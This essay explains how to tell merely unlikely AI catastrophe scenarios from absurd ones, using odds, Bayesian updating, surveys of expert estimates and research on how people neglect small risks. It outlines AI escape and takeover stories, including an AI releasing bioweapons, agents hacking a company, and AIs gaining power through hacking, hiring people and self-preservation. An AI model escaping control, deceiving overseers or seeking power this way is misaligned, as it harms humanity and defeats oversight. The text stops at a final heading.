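# Telling AI risk scenarios that are merely unlikely from those that are absurd

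## What separates an unlikely scenario from an absurd one

An AI risk scenario is a sequence of events in which artificial intelligence does serious harm. People argue most about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for policymakers, defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, and others think it likely enough to merit attention. Much of the public argument relies on phrases like these, which don't state a probability.

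Two people can both honestly say "I don't expect AI to escape human control" and mean very different things. One puts the chance at 10 percent and so considers the scenario unlikely. The other considers it absurd, putting the chance at 1 in 100,000, which is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads seventeen times in a row.

A real study found two groups much like this pair. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them read and argue for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the concerned half finished with a median (the middle answer) of 20 percent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical half, mostly "superforecasters" with unusually good records of prediction, finished with a median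 of 0.12 percent. The middle member of either group could truthfully say "I don't expect it". Yet even the sceptics' figure is 120 times the second speaker's, and many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

### What the number means and what it attaches to

A probability of this kind is a degree of belief, not a frequency, because there are no earlier Earths on which to count how often AI escaped control. Someone who gives a scenario 10 percent should be indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if they draw the one red ball from an urn of ten. If the scenario is human extinction, no one could collect the prize, so the bet is only a thought experiment. Degrees of belief can still be checked against facts, because a well-calibrated forecaster is one for whom, over many questions, the things they put at 10 percent happen about one time in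 ten. A single 10 percent event that fails to happen is very weak evidence against the forecaster.

Odds express the same belief as chances for against chances against. Ten percent is 1 to 9. One in 100,000 is 1 to 99,999.

The 10 percent chance could apply to a single scenario or to a class of scenarios. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes at length a scenario from the website *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, sends drones after the survivors and scans the victims' brains. The scenario class includes this story and every other course of events with the same kind of ending, with or without drones.

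Each extra detail can only lower a story's probability. Suppose a class of scenarios has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a story in that class adds ten details, each with a 50 percent chance given the ones before. The story then has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Someone who finds it ridiculous may be right, but has learned nothing about how likely the class is. People who write such stories tend to know this. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025), for example, expect to be wrong about the details of *A Medium Scenario*, and probably about larger things too. They offer it as an illustration of a plausible future.

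The probability of an "AI disaster" depends heavily on which events the term covers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts and others, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid.

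"Escape human control" has the same problem. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents that year and mentions a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into another company. If those incidents count, the event has already happened and the two speakers have nothing to disagree about. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The two speakers mean the strict kind, which the playbook defines as both severe and hard to reverse.

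### A forecast with four outcomes

A mainline prediction is the course of events that a forecaster considers most likely. Here is an invented forecast for 2045, with outcomes that are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility.

| Outcome by 2045 | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes very capable, people keep control, no disaster | 45% | 9 to 11 |
| AI progress stalls well short of that, no disaster | 30% | 3 to 7 |
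| AI causes a disaster and people regain control | 15% | 3 to 17 |
| AI escapes control and people do not regain it | 10% | 1 to 9 |

The first row is the mainline, but this forecaster thinks it is more likely wrong than right, since the other three rows add up to 55 percent. Saying that a scenario is "not my mainline" is therefore a very weak claim, because it applies to three of the four rows. Someone holding this forecast would not say they expect AI to escape, but they would still give it a one in ten chance.

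The mainline also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. If they split the first row into a future where governments keep AI in check (25 percent) and one where companies manage it by themselves (20 percent), the stall, at 30 percent, becomes the mainline, though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything. The escape row stays at 10 percent. Similarly, in forecasts of dates, the single most likely year (the mode) can differ from the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened (the median).

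Many published forecasts give only the central row. For example, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will resemble earlier technologies, presents its view of the median outcome without trying to quantify probabilities. A forecast like this is worth publishing, but readers can't infer from it whether the escape row would hold 10 percent or 1 in 100,000.

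### The gap measured in evidence

The two speakers' estimates, 10 percent and 0.001 percent, are close together on a chart that runs from 0 to 100, but it would take far more evidence to persuade the second speaker that the scenario is likely than to persuade the first.

The unit here is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, is a single multiplication when the belief is in odds:

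new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose investigators discover that a leading AI system has been copying itself to outside servers. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that they would discover this in 36 percent of cases where an escape is on its way and 4 percent of cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 36 divided by 4, or 9. Multiplying the first speaker's odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives 9 to 9, or even odds. One alarming but imaginable news story would therefore move the speaker from not expecting an escape to thinking it could go either way.

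The second speaker multiplies odds of 1 to 99,999 by the same 9 and gets 9 to 99,999, or about 1 in 11,000. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of about 100,000. Five independent discoveries, each with a ratio of 9, would raise this person's probability to only 37 percent, and a sixth would raise it above 50 percent.

This is a decent test of whether someone really believes the tiny number. A person who says 1 in 100,000 but would be badly shaken by one such discovery probably believes the odds are much higher. The sceptics Rosenberg and colleagues studied said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their estimates, which fits with their 0.12 percent. Their odds differ from the concerned group's by a factor of about 200, compared with about 11,000 for the two speakers.

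### Middling, negligible and the zone between

From here on, a middling probability means roughly 5 to 40 percent, which is too low for anyone to expect the scenario but too high to ignore it. A negligible probability means below about 1 in 1,000, which is what people claim when they call a scenario "laughably unlikely." These are working conventions, since there are no generally agreed cut-offs, and a reader could reasonably set the lower edge of "middling" at 3 percent instead.

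Two people can agree that a scenario's probability is somewhere between 0.1 and 5 percent and still disagree about what to call it. For example, one may call a 1 percent chance of human extinction remote, while the other calls it horrifying. Often they disagree about the decision threshold, the probability above which a given precaution is worth taking.

Many published estimates fall within this range or at its edges. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, the lower edge of "middling", and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Hanania, in *Which Experts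 Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of respondents answered 1 percent or less, the median was 10 percent, and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050.

Averaging these figures would be pointless because they are for different events. But even for a single event, one panel's estimates can fall under every label, depending on the deadline and the pace of AI progress. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 0.08 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, which is negligible by the convention above, and a 10 percent chance that it would do so by 2100 if progress is rapid. The lowest of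 these group figures is still about 80 times the second speaker's 1 in 100,000.

A risk described without a number is hard to place on this scale. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take that to mean 1 percent and another 30 percent.

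### Low numbers, shaky numbers and no number

People often confuse a low probability with low confidence in an estimate, or with a refusal to estimate. A low probability is a claim about the world, while low confidence is a claim about the forecaster's knowledge.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a clear example of a low-confidence estimate in September 2026. He told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate" and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The two remarks are compatible because a person who wavers evenly between 1 percent and 19 percent should answer 10, and should expect that answer to change a lot as they learn more.

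Shaky knowledge is a poor reason for assigning a tiny probability. If someone is 99 percent sure of an argument that rules out escape completely, and the chance of escape is 10 percent if the argument fails, the overall chance is 0.1 percent. That is a hundred times the second speaker's figure of 1 in 100,000. A person needs to be extremely sure of their reasoning to give a number that low, so "nobody can know, therefore it's basically zero" doesn't work.

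The strength of the published evidence for a scenario is separate from the scenario's probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". By this they mean that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, largely because the experiments took place in artificial settings. They say explicitly that the label does not mean a low probability.

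*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* defends refusing to estimate. It argues that a probability carries no authority by itself, that nobody derives estimates of AI existential risk from a validated model, and that governments shouldn't restrict people based on a guess. This is a serious objection to using the estimates in policy, but it doesn't support a probability near zero. The essay also acknowledges that governments have to prioritise, and notes that they don't worry much about alien invasions. Giving alien invasions low priority is a judgement of probability, even if nobody writes it down.

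People who refuse to put a number on a risk often imply a rough one anyway. The columnist in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* treats extinction percentages as late-night dorm-room talk. Yet he sums up the view of Marcus, a prominent AI critic, as too alarmist about timing but "not something to laugh off", which already rules out the near-zero probability of an absurd scenario.

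### Two opposite errors

One error is to treat a middling probability as a negligible one. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment stops people from going about life normally. Wennerberg also describes asking about existential risk at a book talk by the tech critic Paris Marx and getting a laugh from the audience. Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline". Marx may well think the probability is negligible, in which case he and Shlegeris disagree by a factor of at least 250 in the odds. A listener makes the error by hearing Shlegeris's "maybe" and other qualifiers as a politer version of what Marx said. People also make it when they use the absurdity heuristic, which means judging a claim false because it sounds ridiculous, without examining it.

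The other error is to treat a possible outcome as the expected one. The protest group Stop AI has carried posters that read "AI will kill us all". That is a bold forecast if it states what the protesters expect, but it is wrong as a summary of what researchers believe when they put the chance at 10 or 20 percent.

A milder version appears in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), which asks why anyone would invest in a pension when there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everybody before the next football World Cup. The figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who gave it for the next decade. The earlier deadline seems to come from his colleague Jacob Coxon, who resigned that week and said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. His remark, as quoted in the L.A. Times, includes no percentage.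 Applying Hubinger's figure to the earlier deadline makes the claim much stronger. If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance before the summer of 2030 is only about 4 percent. Even at the full 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that AI won't stop a saver from living to need the pension.

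## Why a one-in-ten scenario gets treated as nothing

Few people would board a plane that had a one in ten chance of crashing, yet many who give AI catastrophe roughly that chance act as if it were zero. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people handle unlikely events, and their experiments explain some of this, though they explain the neglect of a 1 percent risk much better than the neglect of a 10 percent one. Social pressure accounts for another part. And some people who write "10 percent" on a survey may not believe it the way they'd believe a 10 percent chance of rain.

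### Insurance bids that split in two

In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose between gambles, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and a certain 5 pounds. The two are worth the same on average, but 72 percent chose the gamble. For losses, 83 percent preferred losing 5 pounds for certain to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. In these hypothetical choices, most people gave the small chance more weight than its probability justified.

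On its own, that result predicts that people will worry too much about AI. But Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that people are bad at grasping extreme probabilities, and so either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them. Their theory doesn't predict which a given person will do.

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. The fair price is the loss multiplied by its probability, so $3.60 at 90 percent and 4 cents at 1 percent. Average bids were near the fair price except at 1 percent, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. The split persisted when the researchers kept the probability at 1 percent, raised the loss to $40 and ran 50 rounds. People may not learn much from 50 rounds, since someone who faces a 1 percent risk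 50 times has about a 60 percent chance of never suffering the loss.

The people who bid nothing may have ignored the risk because its probability fell below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation it discusses is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below such a threshold. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests that the threshold exists because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, which can put people off. The same could easily happen with AI, since assessing an escape scenario properly would take days of reading, and someone who already suspects that the probability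 is small has little reason to start.

*Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002) found that whether people dismissed a risk as below some threshold or paid far too much for protection depended on how worried they were, not on how probable they thought the loss was. In a 2012 experiment with large sums at stake, reported in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger), some participants had only vague information about the odds, and raising the probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on what they would pay. An increase of that size would take the speaker who puts AI escape at 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

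People's worry does sometimes reflect how likely they think a risk is. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2002) compared people's attitudes to a range of risks and found that worry largely explained how much they wanted something done, and that their probability judgements largely explained the worry.

All this helps explain why people dismiss risks of 1 percent and below, but it doesn't obviously explain why they dismiss a risk of 10 percent. The bidders McClelland and colleagues studied went wrong only at the lowest probabilities. At the higher ones, their average bids were about right. Someone who really believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and treats it as zero is making an error that those bidders, on average, did not make.

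### When the feeling sets the response

Probability neglect could extend to higher probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term for what happens when strong emotions lead people to focus on a bad outcome and give little thought to its likelihood. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) draws on work by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. To avoid losing $20, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. To avoid a painful electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times more likely.

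Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that prospect theory does not suggest that the weight people give a probability should change dramatically with the kind of risk.

Sunstein notes that people who neglect probability may treat a risk as nonexistent even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial, though most of his examples are overreactions, such as refusing to fly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If people respond according to their feelings, they will ignore a danger that doesn't frighten them, whether its probability is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. AI may be such a danger for many people. *On AI Doom* (2026) gives its author's impression, from talking to friends and strangers, that people increasingly know about the threat without being emotionally affected by it.

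Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often change what people do, though less than they should. People also pay more attention to the odds when they can see what they would lose by ignoring them.

### Judging likelihood by ease of imagining

People also judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In their 1974 article *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman report asking people how many different committees could be formed from a group of ten. The median guess was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The right answer is 45 in both cases, because every choice of two people to include is also a choice of eight to leave out. People guessed higher for pairs because pairs are easier to picture. The article adds that people can grossly underestimate the danger of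 an undertaking if some of the possible disasters are hard to conceive of.

Experience has the same effect. Sunstein notes that people living on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and that earthquake insurance becomes more common after an earthquake and then declines as memories fade. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests encouraging precautions by reminding people of cases where things went wrong. This is difficult for a permanent loss of control to AI because it has never happened.

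*On AI Doom* attributes the instinct to find AI takeover outlandish to the simulation heuristic, a close relative of availability. It offers the COVID-19 pandemic as a parallel. By its account, in 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks against an estimated need of 3.5 billion in a respiratory outbreak, and the officials in charge of the national stockpile asked for money mainly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines. Their director remembered the anthrax attacks of 2001, but nobody in the system had lived through a serious, fast-spreading pandemic. The example fits, but the essay chose it after the pandemic had happened. A fair test would also count the dangers that were just as hard to imagine and never arrived.

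### Yes, no and maybe

A cruder explanation is that many people don't think in probabilities as specific as 10 percent. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a mental dial with only three settings: it will happen, it won't happen, and maybe.

Tetlock's forecasting tournaments provide some evidence for this. His colleague Barbara Mellers rounded the participants' forecasts and checked how much accuracy they lost. The best forecasters' predictions became less accurate even when she rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points. Ordinary forecasters' predictions lost little accuracy when she rounded to the nearest 20, which suggests that their finer distinctions contained little information. Rounding to the nearest 20 turns 9 percent into zero and 11 percent into 20, so a one-in-ten scenario is on the boundary between being treated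 as impossible and being treated as possible.

Unlike the insurance experiments, the rounding result suggests how people might come to treat even a 10 percent probability as nothing. But it concerns accuracy, mostly on questions about world politics, and doesn't show how people respond to a 10 percent risk.

### From a $40 loss to a one-off catastrophe

The main reason to be careful about applying these experiments to AI is that people who buy insurance get the protection they pay for, whereas a machine-learning researcher can't buy protection from AI catastrophe. Quitting, signing a letter or changing research topic would leave the risk almost unchanged. A bid of zero in the laboratory is good evidence that someone is ignoring the risk, but a researcher who carries on as normal might fully believe the 10 percent estimate and see nothing useful to do about it.

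Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an experimenter knows the number of coloured balls in a basket. In the 2012 experiment by Schade and colleagues, fewer people paid nothing when the odds were vague than when they were known, and the rest paid more. If the result applied directly to AI, people would take more precautions than they would if the probability were known.

The insurance findings also conflict. Other experimenters had people earn $60 in a quiz and then put that money at risk. With the average loss and the insurer's mark-up held constant, people bought more insurance against the less likely losses, the opposite of what Slovic and colleagues found. *Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk*, a study of flood insurance among homeowners, opens by noting that little is known about why people value protection against disasters either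 very highly or hardly at all. If these attitudes are poorly understood even for floods, which insurers have covered for generations, we should not be confident about how the same psychology works for human extinction.

### Waiting for someone else to look alarmed

People can take a risk seriously in private and still act in public as though it didn't exist. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded to the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

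If each of those students had acted independently, with the same 75 percent chance of responding as a student alone, at least one would have responded in about 98 percent of groups. Someone responded in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

These figures come from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. He notes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. Yet people leave when the alarm sounds, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so no one will look foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky concludes that the people sitting in the smoke are mainly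 afraid of embarrassment, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the fire.

One reader objected that schools drill children to respond to alarms, so training may explain part of the difference. Another said he feels even more awkward when an alarm goes off and normally ignores it.

The essay mainly claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, will come without an alarm. There will be signs, but people will always be able to dispute them. Some had named mastery of the board game Go as a sign that AGI was close. When the program AlphaGo beat the best human players, anyone could reply that Go was easier than expected. According to Yudkowsky, leading researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stops feeling difficult, and when their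 systems impress them as intelligent. He thinks these signs will all come too late to serve as a warning.

He also expected that openly worrying about AGI would remain socially risky until the very end. That prediction looks weaker now that Geoffrey Hinton has given his 10 percent estimate to the BBC. His narrower claim, that every piece of evidence will be open to dispute, has held up better.

### Bensinger's puzzle about machine-learning researchers

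In a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 48 percent of those who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed this result in his 2023 post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*. He couldn't reconcile it with how researchers talked about AGI on social media or in mainstream venues. The field seemed to him to assume that things would go well by default and that nothing needed to change until the evidence became overwhelming.

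Bensinger asks people to take their own estimates of the risk of AI extinction seriously when those are closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000. He thinks disaster is very likely, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He also doesn't argue that extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it should dominate, and he says it wouldn't deserve major attention if it were very unlikely. In the comments, he complains that people blur the difference between a scenario that isn't their main prediction and one that is laughably unlikely. His example is the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 gave about a 30 percent chance to a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI capability. Bensinger found that people who had adopted Christiano's general outlook rarely planned for a hard takeoff or explained why they disagreed with his estimate.

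One of his four partial explanations is that researchers confuse conservative predictions with conservative decisions. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is conservative if they assume half the expected traffic, but the bridge's engineer is conservative if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. A researcher who sees their job as making sober forecasts will predict modest effects from AI, and may then treat that forecast as a safe basis for action.

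In 1939, three years before he ran the first chain reaction, Enrico Fermi was, by Yudkowsky's account, 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The physicist Leo Szilard disagreed with him about how to respond to the possibility. Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

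A commenter on Bensinger's post worked out why someone who believes in a 10 percent chance of doom might prefer to sound calm. If the speaker cares only about their reputation, sounding alarmed gains them just 1 point if doom comes, because everyone is dead, and loses them 5 points if the world is still here in five years. The expected score is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5, or −4.4 points. Sounding calm loses them 1 point if doom comes and gains them 1 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8. The points are invented, but almost any plausible values favour sounding calm, even if the probability of doom were several times higher. Sounding alarmed becomes the better choice if the speaker thinks a warning could slightly improve humanity's chances and cares about that more than about looking silly.

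Bensinger's second explanation is the fire alarm argument. The third is that people anchor on familiar technology. Hardly anyone would claim that AGI will resemble AlphaGo in the ways that matter for safety, but many act as if it will be just another machine-learning system. He suspects that some also hold an unspoken belief that history can't end in total ruin. The fourth is that people think about extinction in "far mode", the abstract, detached way they think about distant events. A parent who would be horrified to learn that their child had cancer can discuss human extinction calmly, though it would include the child's death.

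Bensinger's puzzle rests on imperfect evidence. Only 17 percent of the researchers contacted answered the survey, and commenters suspected that worried people were more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't answer would have given a figure below 10 percent, the share with double-digit estimates would fall from 48 percent to about 8 percent. That is an extreme assumption, but "half the field" is too strong. Bensinger's evidence about how the field behaves is also his own impression.

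### Do the researchers really believe the number?

A reader replied in the comments that Bensinger had misread the survey. On this view, most machine-learning researchers have no probability of AI catastrophe in mind, and the number they write down when surveyed means very little. They have a conservative epistemology, in that they doubt abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without more direct evidence. They aren't afraid to make extreme predictions, but they don't think they can learn much from the arguments for extinction, so it isn't among the outcomes they consider.

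The reader contrasted this with the early months of COVID-19, when many experts didn't recommend masks, saying there was no good evidence that they worked. Those experts had at least considered that masks might help, so it was fair to accuse them of making a bad decision out of caution. A researcher who has never seriously considered extinction isn't making that mistake.

Another commenter reached a similar view. He couldn't picture someone settling on 10 percent, after adjusting for how crazy the scenario sounds, and then deciding that everything is fine. He thought such people more likely have only three levels of probability and use "10 percent" to mean "less than half", or that they widened their range out of modesty and don't really believe the result.

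There is some evidence that these estimates are unstable. In a survey cited in Yudkowsky's essay, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation within 121 years. Others, asked instead when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, said 44 years. A commenter pointed out that the first group had just answered questions about several individual occupations, which may have pushed their answer later. But if a few earlier questions can move an estimate by decades, the estimate wasn't a firm belief. The survey questions were about dates, and estimates of extinction risk could be steadier, though it's hard to see why they would be.

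*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried. That may be because learning these ideas makes people worry, or because people who aren't worried don't bother to learn them. Either way, the survey suggests that plenty of experts have never worked out a probability for AI risk scenarios.

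Bensinger partly agrees. He writes that one of the most common attitudes he meets in the field is "I haven't thought about it much". Yudkowsky makes the point more bluntly in his essay. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far away, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. He concluded that most of the talk about distant AGI wasn't based on any model of progress.

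So for most machine-learning researchers, the reply explains more than Bensinger's post does, but it doesn't explain everyone. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study still gave high estimates after arguing with the sceptics, so some people do hold a considered double-digit probability. When such people stay quiet at work, the social explanations are the most convincing available. Embarrassment can silence someone whatever probability they give, and the smoke experiment shows how strong the effect can be even when the danger is in the room. The psychology of small probabilities is the least convincing explanation, because 10 percent is too large for it to apply.

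If the researchers this reply defends never considered extinction, they never judged it improbable either, so their calm is not evidence that it is.

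## Stating the scenario so that it can be given a probability

Before estimating a probability, a forecaster has to decide whether the estimate is for one story about AI catastrophe or for the whole class of such stories. Each detail added to a story lowers its probability without changing the probability of the class.

A detailed story can be much less likely than the class of scenarios it belongs to, even when each detail is more likely than not. If a story of AI escaping human control has ten details, each 60 percent likely given the ones before it, its probability is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 percent. A forecaster could accept that figure and, without contradiction, give a 15 percent probability to AI escaping human control in some way.

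Suppose a critic proves that the story is impossible, perhaps because one step relies on a kind of computer network that doesn't exist. The forecaster removes the story's 0.6 percent, which leaves 14.4 percent for the class out of a remaining 99.4 percent. The chance of an escape falls by only half a percentage point, from 15 percent to about 14.5 percent.

Some objections apply to a whole class of scenarios. For example, evidence that AI systems will never be able to follow a plan for longer than an afternoon would rule out nearly every escape scenario. So when assessing an objection, we should ask how many other scenarios depend on the assumption it challenges.

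### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A prominent recent example is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its middle part tells a story in which an AI escapes its developers' control and humanity goes extinct. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one illustration and don't predict that events will follow it, but they do predict extinction if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's. They think the ending is much easier to foresee than the route. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess champion can be nearly sure of losing without knowing which moves will be played.

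The chess comparison shows only that the position is coherent. Beginners know they will lose to champions because champions have beaten beginners countless times, but there is no such record for humans against superintelligent AI. The book therefore needs other arguments for its ending, and readers should judge those. A reviewer who finds the plot far-fetched may have spotted a weak detail, or a weak assumption that every version of the story needs. The reviewer has to specify which it is for the complaint to help a forecaster.

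The title is also a conditional, so someone could accept it completely and still think extinction unlikely. If they put the chance of anyone building such an AI this century at 10 percent, their chance of extinction by this route is also 10 percent. Another person might be sure that someone will build it but think it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. They would reach the same number, but the two would disagree about how likely the AI is to be built and how likely it is to kill everyone if it is.

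Soares had debated similar questions a few years earlier with Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) lists ways an AI might gain power, from hacking to hiring people. Carlsmith himself calls this kind of discussion "science-fiction-y" and expects any real case to involve mechanisms that are hard for people to anticipate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares's most frightening stories involve advanced nanotechnology. Carlsmith replied that the stories get harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking, but that the biggest danger plausibly comes from things nobody can think of now.

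If he's right, no collection of stories can establish the probability of the class, and refuting the stories one by one can't disprove it either. Forecasters could also defend any probability by appealing to "something we haven't thought of", so a forecaster who relies on unimagined routes should give a general reason to think they exist, such as how much more capable than people the AI is supposed to be.

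### Details make a story more convincing and less likely

Adding a detail to a story often makes people think it is more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations.

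Every future with both the invasion and the suspension is also a future with the suspension, so the second group's answers should have been no higher than the first group's. The geometric mean, which keeps a few large answers from dominating, was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension with an invasion. The same thing happened with 245 students, who gave 2.2 percent to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1 percent to an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly.

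The invasion gave the forecasters a possible cause for the breakdown in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a story supplies a cause, people raise their estimate towards the probability the outcome would have if that cause occurred. A motive has a similar effect. In another of their experiments, students ranked by likelihood the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that possibility included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 percent did.

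Readers can misjudge how probable a class of AI scenarios is if they judge it by a single story. A sympathetic reader's estimate may be too high because the story is well told, with a system that has a goal and steps that each lead to the next. If one detail of the same story sounds silly, a sceptical reader may put the probability of the whole class near zero.

Stories can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. An AI escaping from well-designed safeguards would be a failure of this kind. The company's account of how the safeguards work will read as a series of sensible steps, while the AI could escape in many unlikely ways, none of which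 makes a convincing story by itself.

Simple changes to the question can make this error less common. The researchers asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second question, although it cannot be higher. The error rate fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It fell to 25 percent when the question asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11 percent with both changes.

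The equivalent for AI is to imagine 100 ways the century could go, then ask in how many of them AI escapes human control, and in how many of those it does so as the story describes. Nobody can count futures as they can count men in a survey, so the remedy may work less well here. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the mistake, so their error rates shouldn't be taken as typical.

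### Listing the cases raises the total

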